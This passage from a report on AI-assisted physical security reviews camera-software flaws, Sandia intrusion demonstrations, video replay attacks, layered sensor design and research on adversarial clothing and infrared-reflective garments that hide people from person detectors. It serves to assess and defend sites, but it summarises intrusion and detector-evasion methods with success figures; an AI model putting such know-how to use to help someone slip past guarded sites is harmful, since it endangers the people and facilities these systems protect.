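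An attacker who controls a patrol robot could learn its route, use its cameras and other sensors to inspect places that no fixed camera covers, or send it away from the part of the fence they plan to climb. If the guards rely on the robot instead of walking the route themselves, that area would then have no patrol. The attacker could also alter the robot's video to show an empty yard while someone crosses it.

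### The Axis flaws of 2025

In August 2025, the security company Claroty disclosed four flaws in software from Axis Communications, a Swedish maker of security cameras. The affected products include Axis Device Manager, which updates groups of cameras and changes their settings, and Axis Camera Station, which displays and records their video. Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* describes how the company's researchers found and combined the flaws.

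The most serious flaw let someone who could log in to the server run their own programs on it. The second was an authentication bypass: a backup connection could be reached without logging in. By combining the two, an attacker who could reach the server over a network could take full control of it without a password. A third flaw let an attacker get between a user and the server, impersonate each to the other and alter their messages. Axis's *Security Advisory CVE-2025-30025* (2026) covers the fourth, which let someone with limited access to the computer gain greater rights.

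Once Claroty's researchers controlled the server, they could also control the cameras. Axis lets administrators install extra programs on cameras through the server, and the researchers used this feature to install one of their own, so they needed no additional flaw in the cameras. An attacker in the same position could watch the video, shut the cameras down or hijack their feeds.

The official severity scores are a poor guide to what the flaws could do together. Axis scored the most serious one 9.0 out of 10, or critical, and described it as open to attack by a user who had already logged in. It scored the authentication bypass only 4.8, or medium. But the bypass removed the need to log in, so anyone who could reach the server could exploit the critical flaw.

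Claroty found more than 6,500 servers accessible from the internet through the affected connection, almost 4,000 of them in the United States. Their owners included large companies, government institutions, hospitals and schools. Each server also revealed the name of its network, which would have helped an attacker choose a target.

Noam Moshe, who led the research, explained in his conference slides for *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* why so many servers were exposed. Organisations with several sites wanted to view their cameras remotely, and connecting directly to the server was free. Axis offered a cloud connection that avoided exposing the server, but charged for the data it carried. Users also trusted the direct connection because it was encrypted. Encryption protects messages from outsiders who intercept them, but does not make it safe for a server to act on every message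 it receives.

The number of cameras at risk is less certain. Claroty writes that each server could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras, but elsewhere puts the total at risk in the tens of thousands. That is an average of fewer than 16 cameras for each of the 6,500 servers, so most of the installations may have been small. Claroty counted servers that exposed the connection, but did not report how many still ran a vulnerable version or belonged to sites with serious physical security.

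Axis fixed the flaws through software updates. Its advisory on the most serious one lists Camera Station Pro 6.9, Camera Station 5.58 and Device Manager 5.32 as the corrected versions, and the same two Camera Station releases fixed the authentication bypass. Moshe praised the company's response and said it had answered his report within ten minutes. Axis knew of no public exploits when Claroty published its findings, so the disclosure is evidence only of what an attacker could have done. A server remained vulnerable until its owner installed the update.

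### Three break-ins at Sandia's test site

Clem and colleagues had gone further than the Axis research, which did not include an attempt to enter a building. At Sandia National Laboratories, they attacked the computer systems of a realistic high-security test site and used the results to get past its physical protection. Sandia had built the site from the decommissioned security systems of a former nuclear facility. It had two fences with sensors between them, entry gates, vehicle barriers, cameras, and alarm software from more than one vendor. A wireless link connected the main site to a remote storage bunker.

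In one demonstration, an outsider used a weak point at the bunker to get into the main site. He reached the security network from the bunker, guessed an administrator's password and registered a blank card as a valid badge for the whole site, which he later used to walk in. The attack software was free, and the equipment cost less than $400, not counting a laptop or the attacker's time and expertise.

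Another demonstration also produced a valid badge, but Clem and colleagues assumed that the attacker or an accomplice had already spent a short time in the control building and hidden equipment there. The attacker could then work from more than ten miles away. This attack cost less than $3,000 and targeted access control software from a different vendor. In both cases, the researchers exploited poorly protected servers and network connections around the access control software. They did not use a flaw in the software itself or change the site's settings to make the attack easier.

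An AI camera might not have stopped either intruder. It could have detected a person at the gate, but the access control system would have shown that the person was allowed in. A guard who compared the visitor with a stored photograph might have noticed a mismatch, unless the intruder had added their own photograph when registering the badge.

In the remaining demonstration, Clem and colleagues suppressed the alarms by altering a copy of the alarm software so that the fence sensors still reacted but the operators received no alert. They also imitated the vendor's system for distributing updates, because the attack would work only if a site installed the altered version. Changing the software without breaking its other functions took a high level of skill, which made this attack harder than guessing the password.

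It was also the least complete test. The researchers did not fully carry out the deceptive email to staff or the physical crossing of the fences, and assumed both would succeed. The test included no trained operators, guard patrols or video surveillance. The researchers argue, plausibly but without demonstrating it, that an attacker who could alter the alarm software would also plan for the cameras and guards.

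Clem and colleagues caution that their results do not guarantee that working sites are vulnerable to the same attacks. Other Sandia experts judged the test site representative of modern systems around the world, but this was an internal judgement about a single site. The researchers also did not test the delay and response functions directly. Their strongest finding is that physical separation from the internet did not keep attackers out of this network. They call such isolation, at worst, "a dangerous assumption of a system's security".

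### How a camera can show an empty corridor

Suppressing an alarm leaves the intruder visible to anyone watching the cameras, but video injection can remove the intruder from the picture too. An attacker who controls the camera, the server or the connection between them can freeze the image, replay an earlier recording or substitute different footage. The software then receives images of an empty corridor while the intruder walks through it.

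The detector may work perfectly and still raise no alarm, because its images contain no person. Neither lowering the alarm threshold nor training the detector on adversarial clothing helps. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar result in object recognition research. Attackers exploited an earlier processing step that changed the image, so the system as a whole was wrong even though the model correctly identified the image it received.

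The effect of replacing a camera's video depends on where the attacker does it. If the attacker changes only the operator's display, the detector still receives live images and can raise an alarm, and the recorder may keep the true footage. If the detector runs inside the camera, it can still detect the intruder when the attacker changes the video on its way to the server. To prevent a video alarm, the attacker has to replace the images before they reach the detector or interfere with the alarm itself.

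Operators can also notice signs of a replay. The clock on the screen may show the wrong time, or a shadow may stay still while the sun moves. A guard who should be walking past may never appear. Someone watching several cameras may see a person leave one view and fail to enter the next. A corridor with constant lighting and little traffic is therefore easier to imitate than a fence on a windy night. Cameras that digitally sign their video can make replayed footage easier to detect.

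Security researchers have demonstrated these attacks in public since 2013, when Craig Heffner used flaws in surveillance cameras to freeze a picture at the Black Hat security conference. In 2015, Eric Van Albert and Zach Banks showed at DEF CON, another security conference, that they could intercept a camera's network connection and loop its footage. These demonstrations showed that replay is possible with real cameras, but not that it would go unnoticed at a guarded site. Claroty lists hijacked feeds among the possible effects of the Axis flaws, but it demonstrated control of the servers and cameras, not a replay in front of an operator.

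A fence sensor would still react to an intruder whom the cameras no longer show. But the operator would probably check the alarm on camera, see nothing and blame the wind. In the example at the start of the report, if false footage reduced the operator's chance of judging the alarm correctly from 0.7 to 0.1, the chance of detection would fall from 0.63 to 0.09, even though the fence sensor worked as well as before.

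## The case that layered protection limits the damage

Engineers who design physical protection systems assume that any sensor can fail because of fog, a broken cable or an attacker. They therefore try to arrange a site so that no single failure lets an intruder through. On this view, someone who fools or freezes one camera still has to get past the rest of the system.

### What defence in depth means

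The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* describes defence in depth as a design in which an intruder has to defeat or bypass several protective measures in sequence, ideally by different tactics. The variety of tactics matters more than the number of measures, because a pattern that fools one camera may also fool others of the same model. An intruder facing a camera, a fence vibration sensor and a locked door must evade the camera, cross the fence without shaking it, and get through the lock.

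The handbook also advises combining equipment so that one device makes up for another's limits. A vibration sensor works in the dark but can't tell a climber from a gust of wind, so a camera can help by showing the operator what shook the fence, provided there is light or body heat to detect. Protection should be balanced so that every route into the site is about equally hard, because a heavily monitored fence achieves little if the loading dock has a single camera.

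Counting layers can be misleading, because one layer may provide nearly all the detection. *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility* (Cipiti, Parks and colleagues, 2020), a Sandia paper, simulates attacks on a fictional plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. On one route, intruders face five chances of being detected before they reach an inner wall: 2% at the outer fence, 2% on open ground, 10% from a patrol, 80% at an outer door and 2% on the last few metres. Their chance of reaching the wall undetected is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.98, or about 17%. Without the door sensor it would be 85%.

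Once alerted, guards also have to stop the intruders. In the same model, guards had a 99% chance of arriving before the attack was complete, yet they defeated a group of four attackers only about half the time, partly because detection came so late. A package of improvements, including detection 200 to 300 metres beyond the walls, raised the success rate to at least 90% against every group size tested. But Cipiti and colleagues assumed that combined radar and video would work at that distance and that the security equipment would function as designed. They also left out attacks on computers and control systems.

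The argument for layers is also stronger for some sites than for others. The IAEA recommends protection in proportion to the consequences of a successful attack, so a power station may have several kinds of sensor where a warehouse has only cameras. If a warehouse relies on one AI camera to raise the alarm, an attacker who fools it may face no other sensor.

### How much three sensors help

Suppose a fence has three sensors that each detect 90% of intruders, and the system raises an alarm if any of them reacts. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an intruder is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one sensor is a camera and an adversarial patch cuts its detection rate to 20%, that chance rises to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.8%. The fence still detects more than 99% of intruders.

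| Situation | Calculation | Intruders missed |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors work normally | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
| A patch cuts one camera to 20% | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Clothing cuts two cameras to 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 6.4% |
| All three report through a server that drops every alarm | – | 100% |

In the last case, the sensors still react to almost every intruder, but the operator doesn't receive the alarms. Clem and colleagues produced this effect at Sandia's test site by altering the alarm software. Adding sensors wouldn't help, because their alarms would pass through the same server.

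Even a small chance of a shared failure can outweigh the benefit of extra sensors. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the server, the site misses about 1.1% of intruders instead of 0.1%. A fourth sensor would reduce the misses caused by the sensors from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total would still be about 1%. The owner would gain more from securing the server, or from sending the fence alarm to the guards over a separate line.

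Layers multiply protection only when their failures are independent, and failures can also coincide without any hacking. Suppose two cameras each miss 10% of intruders, but only because fog blinds both on one night in ten. Together they still miss 10%, so the second camera adds nothing. An intruder who waits for fog gets past both every time.

The result also depends on the alarm rule. To reduce false alarms, a site might require two of the three sensors to agree. It would then miss 2.8% of intruders in normal conditions and 15.4% when a patch cuts one camera's detection rate to 20%. The patch does far more damage under this rule because both other sensors have to react whenever the camera misses an intruder.

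Software that combines the sensors' signals can become a shared weakness. Evans notes that such systems may be more robust than a single sensor, but lists their security and validation among the added challenges. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) recommends that sites check their computer networks separately, then test what would happen if an intruder had already compromised them. In one of its example tests, the alarm station receives false data from altered alarm signals or camera pictures, and no one notices. Physical protection engineers thus accept that hacking can defeat several layers at once, but guidance to test for this doesn't show that sites pass the tests.

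### The SINTRA design

SINTRA, a European research project, is developing AI to detect threats at ports, airports and other critical sites. Its *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) describes a layered design for a fence at the Port of Kemi in Finland. Two cameras cover the same stretch of fence from different positions. The site also has outdoor microphones and sensors that detect vibration or someone approaching.

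The software uses each camera's position and direction to estimate where on the ground a detected person is. If both cameras detect someone at the same spot, it records a single event. It compares people's appearance only when their positions leave some doubt. SINTRA's researchers reason that an adversarial patch might fool one camera, but that the other camera, the microphones or the fence sensors would still detect the wearer.

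The two cameras are probably the least independent part of this design. They see the intruder from different angles, which should defeat a flat patch on the chest. But Hu and colleagues designed their texture to work from several angles, and if both cameras run similar detectors, one outfit might fool both. In that case, shown in the table as 6.4%, the site depends mostly on its third sensor.

SINTRA's radar would be a more independent check, though it isn't among the sensors listed for the Kemi fence. The project uses it to track people at an airport, and as a fallback when fog, snow or a sprayed lens blinds the cameras. According to SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), the radar software groups reflections by position, movement and strength, and does not need a deep learning model to find people. A printed pattern that lowers a camera detector's score should therefore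 have little effect on it. However, radar can register false targets from metal surfaces, which are common in ports.

The design also gives each sensor a trust score. The score drops if a camera's picture freezes, its calibration drifts, a microphone goes silent or an approach sensor seems to replay old signals. The system then isolates or ignores that sensor's data. This could catch some of the replay attacks described in the previous section, unless the attacker has also taken over the software that calculates the scores.

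But an attacker could also try to make a working sensor look faulty. If the system ignored the vibration sensor while a patch cut one camera's detection rate to 20%, only the other camera would work normally, and the system would miss 8% of intruders instead of 0.8%. SINTRA also suggests that the system could require more confidence before raising an alarm when its data look suspicious. That would reduce fake alarms, but it would also make it easier for intruders to hide. An attacker might therefore deliberately create suspicious data before climbing the fence.

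Another check compares camera footage with the site's records and raises an alarm if, for example, a truck leaves a restricted area without a recorded permission. SINTRA's researchers argue that a thief would then have to deceive the tracking software as well as the database. That is true if the theft conflicts with the records, as when someone drives off with no entry in the log. But if a hacker or dishonest employee adds a false permission, the records match the movement and the check raises no alarm. The intruder who registered a blank card at Sandia's test site would have passed this check too.

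So far, SINTRA has published a design and the reasoning behind it. The report on preventing attacks contains no detection rates for the Kemi fence, either in normal use or under attack. It recommends testing with white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive attacks, but gives no results from such tests. The accuracy figures in the companion report come from other researchers' systems. That report also acknowledges that tests with coordinated attacks on several kinds of sensor have lagged behind progress in combining the sensors' data. SINTRA is therefore good evidence of how engineers now want to protect AI cameras, but it doesn't establish how well that protection works.

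### Whether operators remain an independent check

Most layered designs end with a person who looks at the alarm and decides what to do. Critics object that operators may respond slowly or stop looking after many false alarms (alarm fatigue). Operators may also accept the software's output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias).

False alarms could cause fatigue among operators. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented site had 60 false alarms a month. If a real intruder appears once every ten years, the operators will see 7,200 false alarms for each real one. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss every real intruder.

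That failure could reduce detection more than losing a camera would. With three working sensors and an operator who judges 70% of alarms correctly, the chance of detection is 0.999 × 0.7, or about 70%. A patch that cuts one camera to 20% lowers that chance to 69%. If fatigue halves the operator's accuracy, the chance of detection falls to 35%, and adding sensors cannot raise it any higher.

An attacker could try to make staff pay less attention to alarms by setting off harmless ones for several weeks before the real attempt. Any loss of attention would be in addition to the backlog that Bandlow and colleagues simulated.

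Automation bias also weakens the human check. If the software labels a crawling intruder as a fox and the operator accepts the label after a glance at the picture, the operator repeats the software's mistake. The more an operator defers to the software, the less protection the human check adds.

These examples show how much harm operator reliance could do, but not how common such reliance is in real alarm stations. SINTRA's researchers treat both fatigue and automation bias as risks, but they report no experiment with operators.

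Their main answer to fatigue is to show operators why the software raised an alarm. One method marks the part of the picture that caused it, so an operator can see whether the software reacted to a person at the fence or to a patch of background. Others estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the result. SINTRA's software writes reports for operators in which each statement links to timed detections and the original recording. These tools should help operators dismiss false alarms faster and for good reasons. They help much less when a pattern prevents the alarm, because there is then no alarm to explain.

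To counter automation bias, SINTRA requires an authorised person to confirm major decisions, such as closing a gate or sending guards. This keeps the software from acting alone on a mistake, but it doesn't ensure independent judgement, since a person can confirm or dismiss an alarm by habit. According to Sandia's planning advice, people assess well once an alarm has shown them where to look. This gives the designers a better argument, and it supports giving operators fewer and clearer alarms, with the original picture beside the software's label.

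Sites can also test how their own operators behave. The IAEA recommends performance tests of staff and procedures as well as equipment. A site could stage intrusions without warning the operators and record how many they recognise. The tests might also make operators more attentive. With one staged intrusion and 60 false alarms a month, about one alarm in 61 would involve a person at the fence, instead of one in 7,201.

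## Whether hiding patterns work on real cameras and unknown detectors

Adversarial clothing was usually designed to fool a known detector, and most designers filmed the wearer from a few metres away. An intruder rarely knows a site's detector or camera and has little control over the camera angle. Critics argue that each of these unknowns weakens a pattern, which would make published success rates a poor guide to how well it works at a real site.

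Road signs provide some of the best evidence for this criticism. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a test from street photographs containing 14,651 signs. They estimated each sign's position, tilt and lighting so that software could paste a patch onto it as if someone had stuck it there. To match the lighting, the software multiplied each patch pixel by one number (for contrast) and added another (for brightness). If those numbers are 0.4 and 0.1 for a shaded sign, a white pixel goes from 1.0 to 0.5. The researchers chose this method after photographing 11 real signs in four places, with and without printed patches, and comparing the results.

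In this white-box attack, a patch 10 inches (25 centimetres) square raised three detectors' miss rates for signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues also tried the simpler test common in earlier research, in which software pastes the patch onto a clean drawing of a sign. For this comparison, they sorted the signs into 11 groups by shape and size.

| Detector | Attack success rate on drawn signs | Attack success rate on photographed signs |
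|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The simple test made the small patch look roughly twice as successful. But larger patches still worked in the photographs. Two 10-by-20-inch patches on each sign made the detectors miss between 50% and 73% of signs in the main test. Clothing covers a much larger share of a person than the small patch covers of a sign, but it also bends and folds.

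### Distance and size in the image

A distant pattern covers fewer pixels, so it has less of the picture in which to affect the detector. Huang and colleagues filmed their clothing with a security camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide, with a horizontal field of view of 87.6 degrees. The table shows roughly how large a 40-centimetre board, like the one in the 2019 study, would appear in the middle of that picture.

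| Distance | Pixels per metre | Width of the board in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 200 | 80 |
| 10 m | 100 | 40 |
| 20 m | 50 | 20 |
| 30 m | 33 | 13 |

At 30 metres, each pixel covers about 3 centimetres, so black and white squares a centimetre wide blend into grey. If the software shrinks the picture to 416 pixels across before running the detector, the board is only about three pixels wide.

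In 2024, Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, argued that earlier designers had simulated distance badly. Their software simply shrank the pattern, whereas a real camera also records the effects of air, lenses and image filters. Air scatters some of the light from the pattern and adds light from the sky:

observed colour = original colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

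Here d is the distance and β depends on how hazy the air is. If β were 0.005 per metre, a pattern 40 metres away would keep 82% of its original colour and take the other 18% from the sky. The camera then blurs the light slightly before it reaches the sensor, and each point on the sensor averages the light that falls on it. Finally, the camera's software adjusts sharpness, contrast and colour. The researchers photographed printed images at several distances to estimate these effects.

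Once the simulation was more realistic, Cheng and colleagues found that the large shapes that worked up close were different from those that worked far away. A distant camera records only the large shapes, while a nearby one also records fine texture. They therefore designed the large shapes mainly for long distances, then added fine texture for short ones. They report that the finished patterns worked at varying distances against three detectors. None of their detectors reliably found pedestrians beyond about 41 metres, so an intruder farther away than that may not need a pattern.

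Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking in patterned clothing 5 to 30 metres from the camera. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, were less reliable at medium and long range than at close range. This is the opposite of what the board results would suggest, since the board looks smaller to the camera as distance increases. The likely reason is that distance also makes the person harder to detect, and the clothing covers most of the body instead of a small square. Even without the pattern, poor light reduced the detectors' reliable range by 2 to 5 metres.

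*A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) shows that a detector's confidence changes with the light and with a person's distance, angle and height relative to the camera, even without an adversarial pattern. Detection is consistently weak in some parts of a street. A researcher who films adversarial clothing in one of them could credit the pattern with a failure that the location caused, so a fair test has to include someone in ordinary clothes at the same spot.

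Distance matters much less if the attacker can change the video itself. Van Lier and two colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), using footage of military and civilian vehicles 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They laid a faint pattern over the whole picture, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They designed it with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector, using only footage from 1,500 metres. At the other distances, the pattern reduced the detector's average precision from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

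This result doesn't support the claim that printed clothing works at long range. The attacker needs access to the video feed, and someone with that access might simply replace the footage. The faint overlay's one advantage is that operators still see a live picture that looks normal, although the vehicle is still visible in it.

### Angle and posture

A camera on a tall pole sees a pattern worn on the chest at a slant. From 60 degrees above the horizontal, a pattern 40 centimetres high on an upright chest appears 20 centimetres high. The head and shoulders, which often carry no pattern, take up more of the picture.

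Huang and colleagues simulated cameras at every angle from level to directly overhead. Their clothing succeeded almost every time up to 60 degrees, but its success rate fell to about 57% between 80 and 90 degrees. They recommend mounting cameras at more than 45 degrees to make such patterns less effective, though their results support an angle steeper than 60 degrees. A camera pointing almost straight down covers only a small area of ground.

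The direction the wearer faces also matters. When the researchers filmed a person from all sides, the success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 was high from most directions but dropped almost to zero from a few directions behind the wearer. An intruder who walks past a camera may show it their front, side and back within a few seconds.

Huang and colleagues filmed people wearing clothing designed to hide them from the smallest version of YOLOv5. They made ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, covering six kinds of movement. The detector found people in ordinary clothing in every frame.

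| Movement in patterned clothing | Share of frames in which the detector found the person |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | 7.5% |
| Standing | 8.7% |
| Running | 15.8% |
| Turning around | 17.6% |
| Swinging arms | 29.3% |
| Walking | 35.6% |

The researchers think swinging limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that it doesn't cover. At 10 frames a second, the detection rate for walking people would give about 21 detections in six seconds, enough to trigger many alarm rules. The researchers did not film anyone climbing a fence. Climbing would also crease the cloth and hide part of it behind the arms.

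Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, found that damage to one small segment can make an entire patch fail, because the software has designed all its parts to work together. They reduced this dependence by randomly erasing blocks of the patch while designing it, so that the remaining blocks had to lower the detector's score on their own.

### The camera's own processing

Software inside a camera processes the sensor's output before a detector receives it. The software fills in missing colour values, removes noise, and adjusts white balance and contrast. Manufacturers do this differently, so the same shirt can have slightly different colours and edges on two cameras. Detectors can still recognise people easily after these changes, but a hiding pattern may need exact colours to work.

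Light has a similar effect before the camera processes the image. When Hingun and colleagues left out their lighting correction, the attack success rate rose by 14 percentage points against Faster R-CNN and 23 against YOLOF. Correcting the pattern's tilt and shape made less difference.

In 2024, Wei, Wang and colleagues tested the same scene with two ordinary cameras and four phones for *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They also designed a patch to work on cameras they had not studied. They trained a neural network to imitate a camera's processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise. Their software then alternated between 20 steps of changing the patch to hide the person better and 20 steps of changing those settings to make the patch fail, until the patch worked under a wide range of settings.

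The table gives the attack success rate against YOLOv5 for photographs of a person carrying each patch.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New patch without the camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch with the camera model | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The results for the 2019 patch support the critics, since changing the camera cut its success rate from 35% to zero. But even without the camera model, the new patch worked more than half the time on every device and 70% of the time on average. Adding the camera model raised that average to about 96%, so an attacker who doesn't know the camera can still partly prepare for it.

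Compression did not reliably help the detector either. When Wei and colleagues compressed the photographs as JPEG files, the full patch's success rate fell only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and the rate for the version without the camera model rose from 70% to about 91%. These figures may not apply to security cameras, which compress video differently and often work at night with infrared lighting. The attack was also white-box, so it tested unknown cameras but not unknown detectors.

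### Detectors the attacker has not seen

A pattern designed to hide people from one detector may have little effect on another, because two detectors can both recognise people well while relying on different parts of the picture. One may depend heavily on the outline of the head and shoulders, and another on the legs or the surroundings. This difference can be larger when the detectors have different designs. A transformer-based detector, for example, lets information from one part of the image influence how it interprets other parts.

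Huang and colleagues reported the following results in 2026. The years show when each detector appeared, and "n" marks the smallest version of a model. For the three newest detectors, the last column is 100% minus the published detection rate.

| Detector used to design the pattern | Detector tested | Type of attack | Wearers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (2017) | YOLOv2 | White-box | 89.7% |
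| YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n (2023) | Black-box | 36.2% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv10n (2024) | Black-box | 33.0% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv12n (2025) | Black-box | 7.6% |
| Various YOLO models | Deformable DETR (2020) | Black-box | 16.2–61.9% |
| Deformable DETR | Various YOLO models | Black-box | 74.1–74.7% |

One pattern hid almost nine in ten people from YOLOv2 but fewer than one in thirteen from YOLOv12n. The YOLOv12n figure may overstate the pattern's effect, because Huang and colleagues did not report how many people that detector missed without a pattern. That number was probably low, since YOLOv12n detected 98.3% of people wearing the least effective rival patterns.

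However, an attacker in 2026 has little reason to design a pattern on a detector from 2017. Huang and colleagues chose YOLOv2 because it was the only detector for which all the rival patterns were available. The patterns they designed on Deformable DETR transferred much better, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on the model the attacker chooses. *UV-Attack* reports a black-box success rate of 49.5% against YOLOv8, which is also higher than the 36.2% in the table.

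It is unclear how well YOLO patterns transfer to Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues report a 79% success rate for the YOLOv2 pattern in one comparison, but a rate between 4% and 30% for YOLO patterns elsewhere in the same paper. Until they explain the difference, neither figure is good evidence.

The TNO overlay also transferred poorly. The researchers trained separate detectors on daylight video and on thermal video from day and night. An overlay designed for one detector reduced that detector's average precision by 75% to 97%, but reduced the others' by only 2% to 42%.

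These results support the critics when the attacker has to guess how the detector works, but an attacker may not have to guess for long. Van Lier and colleagues list insiders, theft and the study of acquired hardware as ways to find out, and note that some systems use open-source models. An intruder who can identify a site's camera and buy the same kind can test patterns at home without alerting anyone.

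### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Success rates in this section's studies range from below 10% to 100%, but much of that range comes from how researchers count success. One choice is how closely the detector's box must match the person to count as a detection. In Huang and colleagues' test on YOLOv2, a plain white patch "succeeded" 17% of the time when the required overlap was 0.5 and 99% of the time when it was 0.9. At the stricter threshold, the detector was still finding most of the people, but its boxes were not accurate enough to count.

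The confidence threshold has a similar effect. Patterns usually do worse in the real world, but Wei and colleagues' patch did much better on the six real cameras than when software pasted it into test photographs, where its success rate was 54%. One reason may be that the digital test counted even boxes with a confidence of 0.001 as detections, while in the real photographs, boxes scoring below about 0.25 seem to have been dropped.

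Researchers also differ in how they count objects that a detector misses even without an attack. In the REAP comparison, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of photographed signs with a small patch and 20.2% without one. Hingun and colleagues counted only signs that the detector had found without the patch, which gave the 39.2% in the first table. Another paper could report the same result as 50.5%, or as an increase of 30 percentage points.

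Two common measures can rank the same patches differently. In Wei and colleagues' digital test, a rival patch called T-SEA reduced the detector's average precision to 21%, while their own patch reduced it only to 38%. But their own patch had the higher attack success rate, at 54% compared with 45%. T-SEA made the detector draw many extra boxes, which lowered its precision without hiding the person.

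Small samples add further uncertainty. Wei and colleagues took 20 photographs for each camera result in their table, so 95% means 19 successes. If the photographs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. They took the photographs in four sessions of five, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Its patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than an intruder would get to most security cameras.

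### A test with commercial security products

None of the studies discussed here tested a security company's own detection software. Huang and colleagues filmed with a camera from Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance equipment, but ran the pictures through openly available detectors. *DAP* (Guesmi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 65% success rate in the physical world against a small version of YOLOv3 running in smart cameras. That is closer to a working system, but YOLOv3 is also openly available. Commercial products may use similar models or very different ones, so it isn't clear whether these results overstate or understate the danger.

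Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests of surveillance systems should cover several cameras and distances, and clothing that someone could realistically wear. A laboratory could do this by buying several widely used products, installing them as their makers recommend and adjusting each to the same limit on false alarms. Clothing designers would submit finished garments before learning which products the laboratory had chosen. Wearing these garments, volunteers would walk, run and climb along complete intrusion routes by day and night, then repeat each route in dull ordinary clothing and in clothing with the pattern's colours scrambled.

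The laboratory would record whether each product raised an alarm and how long it took, instead of counting frames. A 70-second delay would be too long at the site described at the start of the report. With 100 independent attempts per garment, an alarm rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

If the products raised an alarm in time on 95% of attempts in dull clothing and 90% in patterned clothing, the patterns would be a minor problem for those products. If the second figure were 30%, the first view would be right about them, even with an attacker who did not know the detector. In a second round, the designers could buy one of the products and practise on it. Site owners could then compare the two rounds to see how much protection they gain by keeping their choice of product secret.

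## Whether infrared cameras and tracking catch what one camera misses

Most of the clothing tests described so far used colour cameras in good light and scored each frame separately. A guarded site may also have infrared cameras for use at night and software that follows a person from frame to frame. Supporters of layered protection expect these to catch an intruder whom one colour camera misses.

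### Two kinds of infrared camera

A near-infrared camera uses lamps whose light people can't see and records the light that reflects off the scene. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat that people, walls and the ground give off.

Many ordinary security cameras switch to near-infrared after dark. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains why colour patterns then fade. By day, a filter in the camera blocks infrared light. At night, the camera disables the filter and turns on infrared lamps, typically at about 850 nanometres. The sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally to this light, so the picture is grey. Differently dyed fabrics also tend to reflect similar amounts of it, so a brightly patterned shirt can look plain white.

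A thermal camera does not show a shirt's printed pattern in the dark, because the colours all have nearly the same temperature. A pattern that hides someone during the day may therefore fail to hide them at night, unless its designer planned for infrared.

### Hiding from a near-infrared camera

Niu and colleagues planned for infrared cameras by using the position of the lamps. Manufacturers usually mount the lamps around the lens to save space. A retro-reflective surface, like those on safety vests, sends light back toward its source, so it looks bright to a camera beside the lamp. Other materials absorb near-infrared light and look dark. With these materials, the researchers could make any part of a person's clothing look white or black to the camera. Both materials can look dark to people nearby.

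The researchers divided a simulated human body into 31 parts and searched for the combination of black and white parts that most reduced the detector's score. The search began with 1,000 combinations. In each round, the software gave the best-performing combinations the highest chance of being kept, then swapped sections between the ones it kept and occasionally flipped a part from black to white. The attack was black-box, since the software used only the detector's scores. But if it tested every combination on a batch of 300 images, one round required scoring 300,000 images, far too many to show to a site's own camera.

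The researchers then photographed people wearing the materials from all sides as they moved. The target was a standard version of YOLOv5.

| Distance | People detected in ordinary clothing | Attack success rate, all white | Attack success rate, designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 28% | 96% |

The designed pattern succeeded 88% of the time on average. It did worse at 3 metres because the dark material no longer looked fully black and the uncovered head, hands and feet were easier to see. Niu and colleagues infer that the attack is relevant to real security cameras, which usually hang farther away, but they tested nothing beyond 5 metres. The 88% success rate in the filmed tests was also much higher than the 47% to 56% they had measured in simulation against the same detector.

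They also retrained the detector on near-infrared images, which made it easier to fool. In simulation, even random black and white parts hid 80% of people from the retrained version and 13% from the original. The researchers blame the lack of variety in near-infrared images. However, their training images showed only 13 people, so a larger set might have made the detector harder to fool. As defences, they suggest training the detector on such patterns and moving the lamps away from the lens so that the reflective parts no longer look bright. Separate lamps take up more space and can cast shadows or be blocked by objects.

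### Hiding from a thermal camera

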